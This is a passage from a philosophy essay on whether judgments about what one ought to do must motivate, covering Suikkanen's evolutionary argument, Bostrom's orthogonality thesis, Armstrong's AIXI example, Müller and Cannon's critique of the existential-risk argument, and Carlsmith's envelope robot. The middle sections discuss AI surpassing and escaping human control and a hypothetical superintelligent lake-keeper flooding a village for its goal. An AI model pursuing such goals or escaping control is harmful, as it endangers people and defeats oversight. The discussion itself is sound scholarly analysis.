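Evolution could also have given human beings a connection between evaluations and motives, whether or not agency requires one. Jussi Suikkanen's *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* assumes that the connection evolved because it helped our ancestors plan and cooperate, and asks which psychological mechanism natural selection would likely have produced.

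Suikkanen rejects the view that a judgment about what one ought to do consists partly of motivation, because depressed people can make such judgments without being motivated. That leaves two main possibilities. On the direct account, the judgment can produce a motive by itself in anyone with a general disposition to make her mental states coherent. On the indirect account, it also needs something more specific, such as a desire to do whatever one ought to do.

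Suikkanen compares this with the problem facing certain marine bacteria, which have to avoid oxygen. They could detect oxygen directly, or they could use the earth's magnetic field to swim downwards, since deeper water usually contains less oxygen. The indirect method works equally well as long as deeper water always contains less oxygen. When it doesn't, the bacteria that detect oxygen directly do better, provided their detectors are equally good.

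He thinks the indirect mechanism would also be less reliable in people. Suppose a man has scraped his neighbour's car and judges that he ought to tell her. Telling her will cost him money and make her angry, so a weak desire to do what he ought won't be enough. For the mechanism to work, nearly everyone would need a strong desire of this kind throughout their lives, but even our desires for food and drink vary in strength. People also fail to connect their thoughts. A woman may know that firms usually fail after three months of decline, and that hers has declined for three months, without concluding that it will probably fail. In the same way, the man might fail to connect his judgment about his neighbour with his desire to do what he ought, whereas the direct mechanism has fewer parts to connect.

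The argument from strength is less persuasive than the argument from separation. A disposition towards coherence also has to overcome the man's reluctance to pay for the damage, and people surely differ in how coherent they are. Suikkanen could reply that coherence is useful for many other purposes, so natural selection was more likely to make it strong. This is plausible but needs evidence. He also allows that people may have both mechanisms, because one can work when the other fails.

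Even if Suikkanen is right, his conclusion is about what human beings are probably like. On the account he favours, the judgment and the motive are distinct states, so a creature without the disposition towards coherence could make the judgment without being motivated. He also discusses general concepts such as "ought" and "reason", and explicitly sets moral concepts aside. Wallace's Patrick, who sees no reason to meet his moral obligation, could have the psychology Suikkanen describes. His judgments about what he has reason to do would reliably motivate him, and he would still do nothing for the stranger.

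### Intelligence and final goals

The best-known denial that a capable agent must have moral motives is the "orthogonality thesis", which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*, a discussion of artificial agents. According to this thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, where a final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is narrower than practical rationality in Smith's sense. The thesis implies that an agent could be better than any human at chemistry, engineering and politics, and use all of these skills to keep a certain lake at a constant temperature. It doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build such an agent.

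If the Humean theory of motivation is right and no belief produces a motive by itself, the lake-keeper can learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom welcomes this support for the thesis but doesn't think he needs it. He argues that the thesis could be true even if some beliefs, such as moral ones, motivate by themselves. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or its constitution might be so alien that it has nothing clearly corresponding to our beliefs and desires.

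Even simple internalism allows a desire to override moral motivation. If the lake-keeper judged that flooding a village was wrong, it would be slightly reluctant to do so, but would still flood it to cool the lake. This defence requires granting that the lake-keeper has a moral motive, although the motive makes no difference to what it does. We need not grant even that if we suggest instead that the lake-keeper might never form moral beliefs. It would probably have to learn what people call wrong to predict their behaviour, but it could use the word only in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

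So a philosopher can deny that amoralists are possible and still accept the orthogonality thesis, by saying that an agent with no moral motives makes no moral judgments. An anti-Humean might add that such an agent is missing some knowledge, but Bostrom's notion of intelligence doesn't require an agent to know everything. If amoralists are possible, a stronger thesis may also be true, that an agent could judge correctly what is right, as Ines tries to do for Nora, and still have any final goal.

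Bostrom argues for his thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He argues this both for physically possible agents and for idealized ones such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI makes predictions using every hypothesis that a computer program could express, giving more weight to simpler ones, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The rule that assigns rewards is a separate part of the description, so we can replace it without making the agent any worse at prediction. AIXI therefore shows that at least one precisely defined kind of intelligence puts almost no restriction on goals. A critic can reply that this is because AIXI's kind of intelligence doesn't include evaluating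 whether its goals are good.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a similar point in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They examined an argument that artificial intelligence threatens humanity's existence. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI may surpass us and escape our control. They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about surpassing us concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has. They argue that if "intelligence" has the same sense in both premises, at least one of them is false.

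Müller and Cannon are right that a person who can think well about everything except her own goals has a strange gap in her intelligence. But being able to reflect on a goal is different from being moved by the conclusion. The lake-keeper might consider whether a constant temperature is worth the trouble, correctly conclude that it isn't, and go on cooling the lake. An amoralist who reads Singer on famine relief and keeps her money does much the same. To rule this out, they would need to show that an intelligent agent's evaluations must motivate it, and strongly enough to outweigh its existing goals. Their distinction between kinds of intelligence doesn't show that, but it does show that anyone who claims intelligence is compatible with any goal must define "intelligence", because an externalist and an internalist may include different things in it.

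### The robot and the envelope

Joe Carlsmith's essay *The despair of normative realism bot* contains a good example of how an agent's design affects the influence its beliefs about value have on it, though the essay doesn't discuss the orthogonality thesis. Carlsmith is writing about philosophers who think that moral judgments can be true only if there are moral facts beyond anything science could describe. He imagines a robot whose designers assumed that a platinum chest deep inside Mount Everest holds an envelope with a formula that ranks all the worlds the robot could bring about. The robot tries to bring about the highest-ranked world, and treats its own intuitions and desires only as evidence about the formula.

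The robot then studies the mountain's geology and history, and becomes nearly certain there is no envelope. A person might do what she wanted anyway, but the robot can't, because its designers gave it no other way to choose. It may get stuck, or it may reason that its choices matter only if the envelope exists, and spend the rest of its time looking for platinum chests in hidden dimensions. Carlsmith doesn't think this would be foolish, given how the robot works.

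He doubts that he is like the robot. He imagines learning for certain that there are no moral facts of this special kind. He then imagines that he and a friend find a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. They can see that it is in pain and wants to be free, and they want to free it, so they do. He says that how someone reacts to learning that there are no such facts is "ultimately a question of psychology, not metaphysics". He admits that imagining his reaction is only fallible evidence of what his thinking is committed to.

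The robot has an extreme form of the *de dicto* desire that Smith thought was a fetish. It wants only whatever the formula ranks highest, under that description. Carlsmith's concern is *de re*, because he cares about the deer itself. The difference would also appear if someone found the envelope and the formula ranked a world where the deer dies above one where it lives. The robot would walk away from the deer, while Carlsmith might accept that the formula was authentic and free the deer anyway.

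If the formula were the moral truth and Carlsmith judged that it was, he would be acting as a kind-hearted amoralist would. An internalist can say that he hasn't really accepted it as the moral truth if it leaves him completely unmoved. Enoch, who believes in moral facts of the kind Carlsmith rejects, could say that a moral fact gives Carlsmith a reason to act and a sheet of paper doesn't. That may be true, but Carlsmith can have a reason without being moved by it. Knowing how its designers built the robot lets us predict that it would leave the deer, but knowing only how intelligent it was wouldn't.
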